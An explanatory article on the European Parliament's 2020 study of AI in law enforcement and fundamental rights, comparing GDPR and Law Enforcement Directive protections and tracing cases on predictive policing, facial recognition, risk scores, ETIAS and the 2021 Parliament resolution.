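# The European Parliament's 2020 study "Artificial Intelligence and Law Enforcement: Impact on Fundamental Rights"

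## What is the study, and why did it find existing data protection law insufficient?

Gloria González Fuster's *Artificial Intelligence and Law Enforcement: Impact on Fundamental Rights*, published by the European Parliament in July 2020, studies how police, criminal courts and border authorities in the European Union (EU) use artificial intelligence (AI) and how this affects people's rights. Its main conclusion is that the EU may need new legislation for this field, because existing data protection law may not protect people well enough.

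González Fuster is a law professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where she co-directs the research group LSTS. The Parliament's Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) asked for the study, and according to LSTS, the Parliament's Policy Department for Citizens' Rights and Constitutional Affairs commissioned it. Policy departments supply committees with research by the Parliament's own staff or outside experts. Under the study's disclaimer, the author alone is responsible for its opinions, which are not necessarily the Parliament's official position.

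For the study, González Fuster read legislation, policy documents, court rulings, academic work, and reports from data protection authorities, industry and campaign groups, but she collected no new data. This method suits a question about what the law permits, but it is a weaker basis for judging how often a given police system goes wrong. She also did not try to cover the whole field, in which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights had by then counted almost 300 policy initiatives on AI for the years 2016 to 2020.

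The study defines AI broadly, in terms of data, algorithms and computing power. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, was using a similar definition at the time. This broad definition let the study draw on older debates about big data, automated decisions and "algorithmic discrimination", which often concern the same police tools under other names. But it also means that a simple points score and a trained neural network are both called AI, although the score is far easier to explain to the person it affects. The study does not cover criminals' use of AI.

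### The rights at stake

The study assesses the use of AI in law enforcement against the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, which binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. González Fuster lists thirteen Charter rights, from human dignity to the presumption of innocence, and later concentrates on privacy, data protection, free expression and assembly, non-discrimination, fair trial and the rights of the child. These rights apply to police work as they do elsewhere.

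The Charter sets out the right to data protection in Article 8, separately from the right to private life in Article 7. González Fuster points out that the laws putting Article 8 into practice also serve the other rights. For example, a duty to correct a wrong police record protects a person's privacy and may also spare them an arrest. This is why much of the study's legal chapter is about data protection.

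### The argument about data protection law

Most EU debate about regulating AI had taken place within the Digital Single Market agenda, the EU's programme for removing barriers to online business between member states. Participants tended to treat the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data, as the core of the existing rules, or even as the only law worth reviewing. González Fuster considered this the wrong starting point for regulating police use of AI.

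Police and criminal justice authorities normally come under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), known as the Law Enforcement Directive (LED), rather than the GDPR when they handle personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, or to carry out sentences. The GDPR is a regulation and applies directly in every member state, whereas a directive sets out what each state must achieve through its own legislation, so the details differ from country to country. The purpose of the processing determines which law applies, so a police force comes under the LED when it searches for a suspect and under the GDPR when it runs its payroll.

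EU agencies are outside both laws and have a separate regulation. The police agency Europol and the European Public Prosecutor's Office also have their own further rules. In June 2020 the Commission identified ten older EU instruments on police and judicial cooperation that it still had to bring into line with the LED. One person's data can therefore come under several sets of rules, and that person may find it hard to work out which applies.

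Where the GDPR does apply, Article 23 allows EU or national law to restrict most of the individual rights in the regulation's Chapter III, for aims that include preventing or prosecuting crime. The restriction must respect the essence of the right and be necessary and proportionate. González Fuster found no official overview of how governments had used this power, though most had used it. In the Czech Republic, organisations could postpone responding to people's requests in order to protect criminal investigations, and needed only to notify the data protection authority, a requirement that did not apply to courts.

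Member states may also restrict the rights in the LED. They may let the police withhold information, refuse access to a file or decline to explain why they did not correct it, where this is necessary to avoid obstructing an inquiry or to protect security.

Such restrictions have limits, and González Fuster cites the best-known case. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled a directive that required telecoms companies to store data about their customers' communications for use against serious crime. The Court found the directive disproportionate because it covered everybody without distinction, but the ruling came eight years after the directive was adopted in 2006.

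She concludes that the law's protections have large exceptions, which is a narrower claim than saying the law fails. Her argument is hard to fault, because the exceptions are written into the statutes. Nobody in 2020 could say how often the police relied on them, because there was no overview of how Article 23 was used.

### Automated decisions under the two laws

The clearest evidence is in the study's annex, which compares people's rights under each law regarding profiling and automated decisions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their behaviour. The central provisions are Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 11 of the LED.

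| | GDPR, Article 22 | LED, Article 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Fully automated decisions with adverse legal effects or significant effects |
| When lawful | A contract requires the decision, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents | An EU or national law authorises it |
| Minimum safeguards in the text | Under a contract or consent: human intervention, a chance to state one's view, a right to contest. Under a law: "suitable measures" | Human intervention |
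| Sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health | Only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest set out in law, plus safeguards | Only with suitable safeguards |

The differences in the provisions surrounding these two articles matter as much. Under the GDPR, an organisation that takes fully automated decisions must tell people so and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. People can also demand a copy of their data and object to some kinds of profiling. González Fuster found no equivalent of any of this in the LED. In the LED, the right to challenge an automated decision appears only in the preamble, which explains the law but does not itself create rights.

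The comparison is accurate but somewhat one-sided, because it covers only individual rights. The LED also contains duties with no direct counterpart in the GDPR. Police must keep logs of who consulted or disclosed data and, as far as possible, separate facts from personal assessments and suspects from victims and witnesses. Article 11 also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data, which the annex addresses only through the preamble. Member states may add stronger safeguards. However, most of these duties rely on supervisors and internal controls, and do little to help a person find out why a computer singled her out.

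### An example: one person, two algorithms

Suppose a bank uses software to score its customers for fraud. One customer gets a high score, and the bank closes her account without any employee reviewing her case. The bank then passes her file to the police, whose software combines it with other records and ranks her as a likely offender.

The GDPR gives her rights against the bank. She can have errors in her data corrected, and she can ask for a copy of the data and an explanation of how the scoring works and its consequences. The bank must normally respond within a month. If it justified the automated closure by its contract with her or by her consent, she can also give her side, contest the result and insist that an employee review it. These rights apply unless a national law made under Article 23 has restricted them.

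Her rights against the police come from the national law that implements the LED, but nothing in the LED expressly obliges the police to tell her that they have profiled her. If she asks, she can in principle learn whether they hold data about her, for what purpose and on what legal basis, along with any information they have about its source, which might lead her back to the bank. She can have wrong data corrected and unlawfully held data erased, but the LED gives her no right to an explanation of the ranking or to object to it.

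If the ranking alone triggers a measure that seriously affects her, a law must authorise this and she can demand human intervention. But if an officer looks at the ranking and then decides to stop her car, the police can argue that Article 11 does not apply because the decision was not fully automated.

The police may also refuse her access to the file. Normally they must tell her so in writing and give reasons, but they need not if doing so would harm an investigation. She can then ask the data protection authority to check on her behalf. The authority must tell her at least that it has made the necessary checks and that she can go to court, but the LED does not require it to tell her what it found.

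### Guidance and case law since 2020

González Fuster also criticised the European Data Protection Board, in which the national data protection authorities agree on common guidance. She called its work on law enforcement "noticeably weak" and included a screenshot of its web page for police and justice guidelines, which was empty on 7 July 2020. The Board had endorsed detailed guidelines on automated decisions and profiling under the GDPR but had nothing comparable for the LED, although its predecessor had issued an opinion on key issues of the directive in November 2017.

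The consultation draft of the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2022 on the use of facial recognition technology* (2023) is dated 12 May 2022, and the final text is dated 26 April 2023, nearly three years after the study. In its announcement, *EDPB adopts final version of Guidelines on facial recognition technology* (2023), the Board insisted on strict compliance with the LED and repeated an earlier call to ban some uses. An annex to the guidelines works through hypothetical cases. As Biometric Update reported in *EU data watchdog publishes guidelines on facial recognition in policing*, the Board considered it disproportionate to build a face database from images scraped off the internet, or to use facial recognition to investigate a riot. It found automated border control and the identification of abducted children compatible with EU law. The guidelines go a good way towards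 meeting the study's complaint for facial recognition, but they give much less help to a police force that wants to score people for risk.

In 2020 lawyers also disagreed about whether Article 22 of the GDPR bans automated decisions or merely gives people a right that they must invoke. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. The agency described its method in broad terms, kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that its business partners made the actual decisions.

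The Court held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. It also held that producing the score can itself be the "decision" if the lender draws strongly on it. In this case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. Any other reading would have left a gap, because the agency would have owed the woman no explanation if it had decided nothing, and the bank could not have given one without knowing how the score was calculated. The judgment did not outlaw credit scores. A score may still fall under one of the three exceptions, though the agency must then meet extra requirements (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

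The Court was interpreting the GDPR, so the judgment does not settle what Article 11 of the LED means. But both laws use the phrase "based solely on automated processing", and a defence lawyer could argue that a risk score which officers follow almost every time is already a decision. If courts accepted that, the woman in the example could demand human intervention even though an officer had stopped her car. She would still get no explanation of the score, because the LED lacks the GDPR's rule on disclosing the logic involved. The judgment also widened the gap between the two laws by holding that, even where national law authorises an automated decision under the GDPR, people must be able to state their view and challenge the outcome.

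Article 22 may change. González Fuster noted in 2020 that reopening the GDPR to deal with automated decisions could weaken it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that includes a new version of the article. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The first draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Negotiations on the final text come next, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

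## What did it find about predictive policing, facial recognition, courts and borders?

By 2020, police forces, courts and border agencies were using or testing tools that raised these legal problems. González Fuster groups the tools into four fields: predictive policing, facial recognition, criminal justice and border control. She collected no data of her own and relied on existing cases, many of them British or American. The Charter has never applied in the United States, and Britain left the EU in January 2020, so these cases show what can go wrong but do not settle what EU law allows.

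### Predictive policing

Predictive policing means using data analysis to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit or suffer it. González Fuster cites a classification with four types of forecast:

- places and times with a higher risk of crime
- people at risk of offending or reoffending
- the likely identity of perpetrators, using profiles that resemble those of past offenders
- people or groups likely to become victims

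Police often buy the software from private companies, and some of the data comes from banks, telecoms firms or travel companies that collected it for their own business. EU rules against money laundering also require banks to assess how risky their customers are and report suspicious activity to a national financial intelligence unit. González Fuster warns that labelling people as suspects in this way may affect the presumption of innocence.

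Her main example is the Gangs Violence Matrix, a database of people, including children, whom London's Metropolitan Police linked to gang violence. The police had used it since 2012. They scored each person on evidence of violence and weapons offences, and on intelligence about, for example, their access to weapons. The score put the person in a red, amber or green band, according to how much harm a suspected gang member might do or how much danger a potential victim faced. González Fuster describes no machine learning in the Matrix, so it counts as AI only under her broad definition.

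Amnesty International complained in 2018 that the police would not disclose details of the scoring and that it was unclear how they used the scores. Amnesty also saw a risk of discrimination. That year, the British data protection regulator served an enforcement notice on the force for breaking data protection law.

The human rights group Liberty brought a legal challenge against the Matrix in 2022, and the police agreed to redesign the database before the case came to court. By then they had removed more than 1,100 people from it, according to Computer Weekly's *Met police removes nearly two thirds of people from Gangs Matrix*. The Metropolitan Police stopped using the Matrix on 13 February 2024 and planned to assess violence with a new tool, the Violence Harm Assessment. The force deleted the old data a year later, as the Home Office minister Sarah Jones confirmed in the parliamentary answer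 *Gangs* (2025). Human rights groups expected the new tool to have the same problems, according to Computer Weekly's *Met Police to scrap and replace 'racist' Gangs Violence Matrix*.

Replacing a tool does not correct the police records it uses. Police statistics show how the police responded to events in a community, not necessarily all the crime there. González Fuster also cites research by Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, who found that some American systems used data from periods of racially biased and even unlawful policing.

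Forecasts based on such records can lead to new records that seem to confirm them. For example, two districts might have equal amounts of drug dealing, but the police patrol one twice as heavily and so record twice as many offences there. Software trained on these records rates that district as twice as risky. If the force assigns patrols in proportion to the forecast, it will again record twice as many offences there, and the forecast will look correct. If it instead sends all its extra officers to the top-ranked district, the gap in recorded offences will grow.

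This argument is strongest for offences that police discover on patrol and weaker for burglary, which victims usually report. Removing personal data from the system does not solve the problem. Germany's Data Ethics Commission warned in 2019 that forecasts about places can lead to excessive police checks in "hotspots", and so to ethnic or social profiling of the people who live there. González Fuster explains the mechanism well but gives no measurements of it from a European police force.

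### Facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares facial features in two or more images. It can confirm that a traveller matches her passport photo, or search a database for an unknown person's face. EU data protection law gives extra protection to data processed in this way. Live facial recognition, which scans people as they walk past a camera, was the most controversial police use.

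South Wales Police tested a live system called AFR Locate at about 50 public events between May 2017 and April 2019. The Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020) describes how it worked. The software picked out faces from a video feed, at up to 50 per second, and compared them with a watchlist of usually 400 to 800 people. The list could include suspects, people wanted on warrants, vulnerable people and people of interest for intelligence purposes. The software automatically deleted images that did not match and alerted an operator, usually a police officer, to any that did. The operator then looked at the images and decided whether to intervene. The system may have scanned around 500,000 faces, nearly all of people who were not on any list.

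One of these people was probably Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had been near the cameras in Cardiff twice. He sued the force and lost in September 2019. González Fuster correctly reported that the court had found the system lawful, but her account was soon out of date. On 11 August 2020, weeks after she finished the study, the Court of Appeal ruled for Bridges on three of his five grounds:

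- The rules left officers too much discretion over where to use the system and whom to put on a watchlist.
- The force's data protection impact assessment was deficient, because it assumed that the system did not infringe the right to private life.
- The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court noted that there was no clear evidence that it was.

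Bridges lost on proportionality because the court considered the potential benefits great and the effect on him minor. The court therefore required clearer rules and better checks, but did not rule out live facial recognition.

British police have continued to use live facial recognition. In April 2026 the High Court upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy on it. The software had mistaken one of the claimants, a community worker named Shaun Thompson, for his brother, who was on a watchlist. Police stopped Thompson and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give his fingerprints, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*. But the court examined the force's general policy, not the facts of Thompson's stop, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Britain's facial recognition boom runs on police policy, not statute*. On the day of the ruling,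 *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reported that an appeal would follow. The government had consulted the public on a new legal framework between December 2025 and February 2026.

Several of the EU disputes over facial recognition in the study did not involve the police. In February 2020, a French court stopped a trial of the technology at the entrances of two high schools, partly because pupils could not freely refuse consent. The Swedish data protection authority fined a municipality for using facial recognition to monitor school attendance, but also authorised some police uses. González Fuster is also concerned that police use could threaten freedom of expression and assembly, because cameras at a demonstration can take away the anonymity of a crowd. She mentions children in particular, because many were then joining climate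 protests.

She also discusses Clearview AI, an American company that built a database of faces from images on online platforms. A police officer could upload a photo of an unknown person and look for matches. In February 2020 the media reported, based on leaked documents, that the company had contracts with thousands of police agencies, companies and individuals around the world, including in Europe.

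Members of the European Parliament asked the European Data Protection Board about police use of Clearview AI, and the Board replied by letter on 10 June 2020. It accepted that police may, in certain circumstances, compare images with official databases established by EU or national law. It said that using Clearview AI would be fundamentally different, because police would share personal data with a private company outside the EU, which would compare it with a mass of pictures from the internet. The Board doubted that any EU or national law provided a legal basis for this. Its 2023 guidelines, which rejected face databases built from scraped images, were consistent with the letter.

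### Criminal courts and secret risk scores

Some courts and police forces use software to estimate how likely a person is to offend again. It typically compares facts about the person, such as their criminal history, with data about earlier offenders and produces a score. Judges can consider the score when deciding on a sentence or probation.

The best-known example is COMPAS, an American system. According to González Fuster's summary, a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be rated at risk of offending. Software can produce such a gap without using race as a variable if other variables are closely linked to race. Using criminal history may also carry over the bias in police records. The gap alone does not show how much each of these causes contributed.

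Defendants may also be unable to find out how the software calculated their score. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS score although the method behind it was secret, but required that judges receive a warning about the limitations of such scores. Defence lawyers in a Washington, D.C. juvenile case challenged the scientific basis of a different tool, SAVRY, and the judge refused to allow its use in that case.

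In England, Durham Constabulary introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool in 2017 to help officers make decisions about people in custody by estimating their risk of reoffending. Officers were supposed to weigh the tool's score alongside other factors. The tool originally used a private company's data that sorted consumers into groups. This caused controversy, and the police later dropped the data.

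González Fuster cites researchers who in 2018 described predictive tools as very rare in European criminal trials, so her concerns about courts were largely about future use. They involve the right to a fair trial, including the presumption of innocence and the right to know the nature of an accusation. She also questions whether courts should judge a person by what similar people have done. Germany's Data Ethics Commission considered algorithmic proposals for judgments highly problematic, even if they were non-binding.

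The closest European precedent came from SyRI, a system the Dutch government used to detect fraud, including benefit fraud. SyRI linked data such as work, tax, housing, debt and benefit records, then produced risk reports on people it flagged as worth investigating. Civil society groups and two individuals sued.

On 5 February 2020 the Hague District Court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The law did not explain which facts could indicate a higher risk, how the risk model worked or how the authorities had validated it, so people could not defend themselves against a risk report. The court also saw a danger of bias, for instance against people with an immigrant background, because the authorities had used the system in neighbourhoods they regarded as problem areas.

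Secrecy was a main reason the Dutch court stopped the system, whereas the judges in *Loomis* had responded to it with a warning. The Dutch ruling is also more useful to EU readers, because the Convention binds every member state.

### Borders: how ETIAS works

The study's most detailed example is the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), which the EU created by law in 2018. Travellers who do not need a visa will have to get an authorisation from it before visiting 30 European countries. Take a 24-year-old cook from Brazil who wants to visit Lisbon:

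1. She applies online or through an app and gives details such as her date of birth, nationality, home address, education and occupation.
2. The system compares her details with several EU databases and with data from Europol and Interpol. It also checks a watchlist of people whom the authorities suspect of terrorism or other serious crime, or have reasonable grounds to believe will commit it.
3. It compares some of her details with "risk indicators", which describe types of traveller thought to pose a security, illegal immigration or health risk.
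4. If nothing matches, she gets her authorisation automatically. Frontex, the EU's border agency, expects this to happen with about 97% of applications.
5. If something matches, this is a "hit". Staff at Frontex check it and, where needed, pass the application to officials in the responsible member state, who make the final decision. If the hit comes from a risk indicator, these officials must assess her individually and cannot refuse her automatically.

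The European Commission defines the risks, partly from statistics on groups of travellers who overstay or are refused entry unusually often. A unit at Frontex then writes the indicators. If young Brazilian cooks had often overstayed, the applicant could get a hit because of what other people had done. The law forbids basing indicators on characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion or political opinion, but allows education and occupation. González Fuster concludes that this leaves some room for discrimination. The human check should catch some mistakes, but people who fit an indicator will still face extra scrutiny.

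The cook's data also comes under several laws, depending on who uses it and why:

| Who uses the data, and why | Law that applies |
|---|---|
| Frontex and eu-LISA, the agency that manages the system | Data protection regulation for EU institutions |
| National officials deciding on the application | GDPR |
| National authorities assessing it for terrorism or serious crime | LED |
| National police searching the system in a criminal investigation | LED |
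| Europol searching it for the same purpose | Europol Regulation |

When a traveller applies for authorisation to enter under ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation system, the authorities must tell them how to see, correct or erase their data. González Fuster points out that the authorities do not have to tell applicants at that stage about their rights regarding profiling and automated decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' use of data, also warned that people might find it very difficult to exercise their rights under ETIAS.

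ETIAS is not yet running. The Commission had planned to launch it in the last quarter of 2026 but postponed it without setting a new date, according to Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*. In October, Corry (2026) reported in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* that a launch was unlikely before 2027. The EU first wants its new biometric border register, the Entry/Exit System, to run without problems. So nobody knows yet how often the risk indicators will produce hits, or which travellers they will affect most.

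### The passenger data ruling

A comparable system for air travel is already running. Under the EU's 2016 Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive, airlines send passengers' booking data to a national unit in each member state. The unit compares the data with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria", which are meant to find people involved in crime whom the police do not yet know (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

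When González Fuster wrote, a Belgian human rights group's challenge to this system was pending before the EU's highest court. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022) upheld the directive, but only on a narrow reading. Member states may use the system only against terrorism and serious crime with a link to air travel. They cannot keep every passenger's data for five years, and they need objective evidence of a risk to keep any of it beyond six months. They may include all flights within the EU only if they face a genuine terrorist threat.

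The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention or review. According to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, it reasoned that the opacity of AI could make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone, which would deprive that person of an effective remedy in court. The ruling leaves open whether a unit could use a model whose criteria stay fixed after training, though such a model may be just as hard to explain.

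The Court noted that the system had produced a "fairly substantial" number of false positives in 2018 and 2019, and said that its suitability depended essentially on proper human checks. Member states must therefore give staff clear rules for reviewing hits, and passengers must be able to understand the criteria well enough to decide whether to go to court. The ruling does not directly cover ETIAS, but ETIAS also combines criteria written in advance, automated comparison and human review, so a traveller refused after a hit could cite the ruling to demand an explanation of the risk indicators.

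## What did it recommend, and did the Parliament's 2021 resolution follow it?

González Fuster ends the study with six recommendations for EU policymakers:

1. Assess how well existing law protects people, including the exemptions in national law.
2. Design AI rules with policing in mind from the start.
3. Consider special rules for certain practices, such as live facial recognition.
4. Clarify how ethical guidelines relate to the law.
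5. Make EU-funded AI research more transparent.
6. Keep watch on the measures that governments took against Covid-19.

The study does not propose banning any technology or imposing a moratorium (a temporary halt). It reports that others wanted a moratorium, but it mostly advises lawmakers on what to examine before they legislate. In October 2021 the Parliament went much further and called for several bans and a moratorium. Some of the Parliament's demands overlap with the study's recommendations, but most of them were already in circulation before the study came out.

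### Advice on legislation

She recommended assessing existing law because she thought the GDPR was the wrong starting point for police use of AI. She wanted policymakers to examine the Law Enforcement Directive, the data protection regulation for EU institutions, and the national laws that implement or restrict these rules, as well as what happens in practice. In a Eurobarometer survey, most people in the EU had never heard of their right to have a say when a computer makes a decision about them. She left open whether the EU needed new legislation or could close the gaps by applying current law more consistently.

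Her advice to design rules for policing from the start concerns police exemptions from general laws. For example, a general AI law might require every organisation to explain its systems to the people they affect, but exempt the police so that suspects could not learn about investigations. People would then have the least protection where a mistake could lead to the loss of their freedom.

González Fuster suggested other safeguards to make up for such secrecy. One example is in the 2020 guidelines on algorithms from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Under them, authorities should publish their assessments of how high-risk systems affect human rights and put any confidential details in a separate appendix for supervisors. An independent body could then check a police system without alerting suspects.

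She thought live facial recognition in public spaces needed urgent attention and possibly its own rules. But she did not want this issue to distract lawmakers from other tools, and she supported calls for rules on all algorithmic decision-making by the police. She did not spell out what either set of rules should contain, such as whether police may scan a crowd, for which crimes, and with whose permission.

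### Ethics guidelines

The recommendation on ethics is mainly a response to the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019 by an expert group that the Commission had set up. The experts wrote that trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust, but their guidance covered only ethics and robustness. They assumed that developers would comply with the law and did not explain what it required.

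González Fuster objected that the group used "fundamental rights" both for rights that courts can enforce and for moral entitlements that may have no legal force, so readers could not always tell which it meant. The Commission added to the confusion by welcoming the guidelines without mentioning that they left out the law.

Her practical concern was that ethical guidelines might not give people a remedy. If the police violate someone's Charter rights, that person can go to court, but they may have no grounds to sue over a breach of voluntary guidelines. She also cited a warning by Council of Europe experts that some organisations talk about ethics to avoid strict regulation. She accepted that ethical guidance can be useful, as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for legal duties.

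### EU-funded research and iBorderCtrl

The EU also funds research into police and border technology. González Fuster found that the Commission gave applicants for this funding poor guidance on data protection. For example, it told them that the LED might apply if they used data from the police. She pointed out that the GDPR applies when the purpose is research, even if the data comes from the police.

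She also complained about secrecy. One EU project, TENSOR, which ended in November 2019, developed tools to help police detect terrorist activity and recruitment online. In July 2020 its website listed four public reports, but none was about law or ethics, and none could be downloaded.

The most controversial project was iBorderCtrl, which tested a kind of lie detector for travellers. It ran from September 2016 to August 2019, and the EU paid its entire cost of about €4.5 million, according to AlgorithmWatch's *iBorderCtrl*. Its partners included police or border guards from Hungary, Poland and Latvia.

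Travellers would answer questions in front of a webcam before their trip. Software would then analyse their microgestures (tiny facial movements) to estimate the probability that they were lying. *EU project iBorderCtrl* (2021) explains that a border guard would have to verify the result because the LED restricts fully automated decisions.

*The politics of deceptive borders* (2019) challenges the assumption that such systems work as their developers claim. If microgestures do not reveal lies, having a border guard check the system's score is a weak safeguard, because the guard has no independent way to tell whether the score is right.

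In *Parliamentary question* (2020), the Home Affairs Commissioner, Ylva Johansson, defended iBorderCtrl as completed research in which lie detection was only one of several components. She promised public reports later that year. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member of the European Parliament (MEP), was not satisfied. He wrote in about:intel that he had gone to court over the project's secrecy.

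Patrick Breyer also published passages that the EU had blacked out in a project document. By his account, the project partners acknowledged that using the lie detector at borders would require new legislation and planned to promote it. If so, the project was more than a neutral test of a technology, which supports the study's case for openness.

The EU's General Court ruled partly in Breyer's favour in December 2021. In September 2023 the Court of Justice dismissed his appeal for wider access to the documents.

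### Covid-19 measures

During the pandemic, governments collected data that the police might later want to use. Telecoms companies shared data on people's movements, and many countries introduced contact-tracing apps. Traditional contact tracing starts with someone who is or may be infected, while an app records contacts in advance, for as many people as possible, in case the information becomes useful.

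González Fuster also worried that governments were weakening legal protections at the same time. In May 2020 Hungary suspended some rights under the GDPR. French police used drones to enforce the lockdown and argued that the drones collected no personal data, because officers only watched the images live and could not identify anyone. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, rejected this argument on 18 May 2020, because the drones could fly low enough to film people in detail.

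Few of these measures used AI, and the study does not show that police obtained data from contact-tracing apps. Her recommendation was a precaution against possible later use.

### How the Parliament drafted its resolution

While González Fuster was working on the study, LIBE was preparing its own position on AI in criminal law. This was an own-initiative resolution, which the Parliament adopts without a legislative proposal before it and which binds nobody. The main steps were:

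- **20 February 2020:** LIBE held a hearing on the subject. Some of its members also visited the United States that month.
- **8 June 2020:** The date of the first draft, by the Romanian MEP Tudor Ciuhodaru.
- **20 July 2020:** The date of LIBE members' proposed amendments, 204 in total.
- **24 July 2020:** The announcement of the finished study.
- **29 June 2021:** LIBE approved the text by 36 votes to 24, with 6 abstentions, according to Paulic, in *MEPs concerned about use of artificial intelligence by police and judicial authorities*. The Bulgarian MEP Petar Vitanov was now in charge of it.
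- **6 October 2021:** The full Parliament adopted it by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions.

Ciuhodaru's draft already included a moratorium on facial recognition by law enforcement and compulsory fundamental rights impact assessments before authorities use an AI system. González Fuster reports this, and eucrim's *AI Reports Discussed in EP Committees* confirms it. These two demands therefore cannot have come from the finished study. But MEPs negotiated for almost a year after the study came out, so it could still have affected the final text.

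The table compares the study's recommendations with the most relevant paragraphs of the European Parliament's resolution *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021).

| Paragraph | What the Parliament wanted | Closest recommendation | Earlier source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Compulsory fundamental rights impact assessments, public where possible | Design rules for policing | June 2020 draft |
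| 24 | No AI predictions of who is likely to commit a crime | Special rules | Amendments of 20 July 2020 |
| 26 | Permanent ban on recognising people in public by gait, voice and similar features | Special rules | Data protection supervisor's opinion, June 2020 |
| 27 | Moratorium on facial recognition that identifies people | Special rules | June 2020 draft |
| 28 | Ban on police use of private face databases, such as Clearview AI's | Special rules | Amendment of 20 July 2020 |
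| 31 | Ban on biometric mass surveillance, and no EU funding for research likely to lead to it | Special rules; EU-funded research | Amendment of 25 June 2020 |
| 35 | Guidelines, a study of the LED, and possibly new legislation | Assess existing law | Partly a 2017 resolution |

The resolution does not mention Covid-19. On ethics, MEPs cited the expert group's guidelines as a description of trustworthy AI, the opposite of what she might have hoped, but they also insisted that AI must comply with the Charter.

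### Where the wording came from

Two MEPs who followed the file for their political groups supplied much of the resolution's text. One was Dragoş Tudorache of the liberal group Renew Europe. On 20 July 2020 he proposed stricter conditions for ending the moratorium, the passage on Clearview AI, and language against predicting people's behaviour (Parltrack, *Activities of Dragoş TUDORACHE related to 2020/2016(INI)*).

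The other was Breyer, of the Greens/EFA group. He proposed the ban on biometric mass surveillance in the Legal Affairs Committee on 25 June 2020 and again in LIBE on 20 July, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Patrick BREYER related to 2020/2016(INI)*. None of the 56 amendments listed for the two MEPs cites the study.

Breyer also drafted the passage about the American trip. Police in New York City and Cambridge, Massachusetts, had told the visiting MEPs that they had dropped predictive policing, partly because it did not work well, and had turned to community policing. The resolution adds that crime fell as a result. It gives no figures, and crime can fall for many other reasons, so this is weak evidence against predictive policing.

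Paragraph 26 of the resolution probably draws on the European Data Protection Supervisor's Opinion 4/2020 of 29 June 2020. The Supervisor supported a moratorium on automated recognition in public spaces of faces, gait, fingerprints, DNA, voice and other features until the EU had proper safeguards. MEPs called for a permanent ban on recognising almost the same features, but left out faces, which they covered separately. The resolution therefore treats gait recognition more strictly than facial recognition.

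Another similarity may come from the Council of Europe's guidelines, which recommend that authorities conduct impact assessments "as openly as possible". Paragraph 20 uses the same phrase. An amendment in LIBE, listed by Parltrack, had already proposed the phrase. González Fuster discusses both the guidelines and the Supervisor's opinion, so MEPs could have found these ideas in her study or in the originals.

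The resolution's list of sources includes the LIBE hearing and the American trip, but not the study. Breyer had proposed adding the hearing and the trip, and both were in the compromise text of June 2021 (European Parliament, *AI in criminal matters*, 2021). MEPs could have added the study in the same way. Still, its absence does not prove that nobody used it, because the list also leaves out Opinion 4/2020 and the Council of Europe's guidelines on algorithms.

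If the study influenced the resolution, it most likely did so in paragraph 35. There the Parliament promised to examine how the LED was working, particularly when authorities used new technologies, and asked the Commission to consider whether police use of AI needed specific legislation. Both points closely match González Fuster's advice.

But MEPs had similar ideas of their own. In July 2020 Breyer had called for legislation, or at least guidelines, on police profiling and AI. His wording resembles that of the Parliament's 2017 resolution on big data. Another amendment would have urged the Commission to propose replacing the Law Enforcement Directive (LED) with a regulation, but the final resolution does not include this.

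In December 2022, the Parliament did publish a study of how member states had implemented the LED. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou and Thomas Marquenie wrote it at LIBE's request.

### A moratorium and a ban

The Parliament made two separate demands about facial recognition, which some press reports merged. For example, *MEPs back ban on AI-driven mass and indiscriminate surveillance* (Rogal, 2021) described a ban on police use of the technology, "at least in the form of mass surveillance", but did not mention the moratorium.

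The moratorium in paragraph 27 covers systems that identify people for law enforcement purposes, except to identify victims of crime. It would last until all of these conditions were met:

- The technical standards fully respect fundamental rights.
- The results are free from bias and discrimination.
- The law provides strict safeguards and democratic oversight.
- There is empirical evidence that the technology is necessary and proportionate.

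The ban in paragraph 31 has no end date. It covers any processing of biometric data, including facial images, for law enforcement that leads to mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces.

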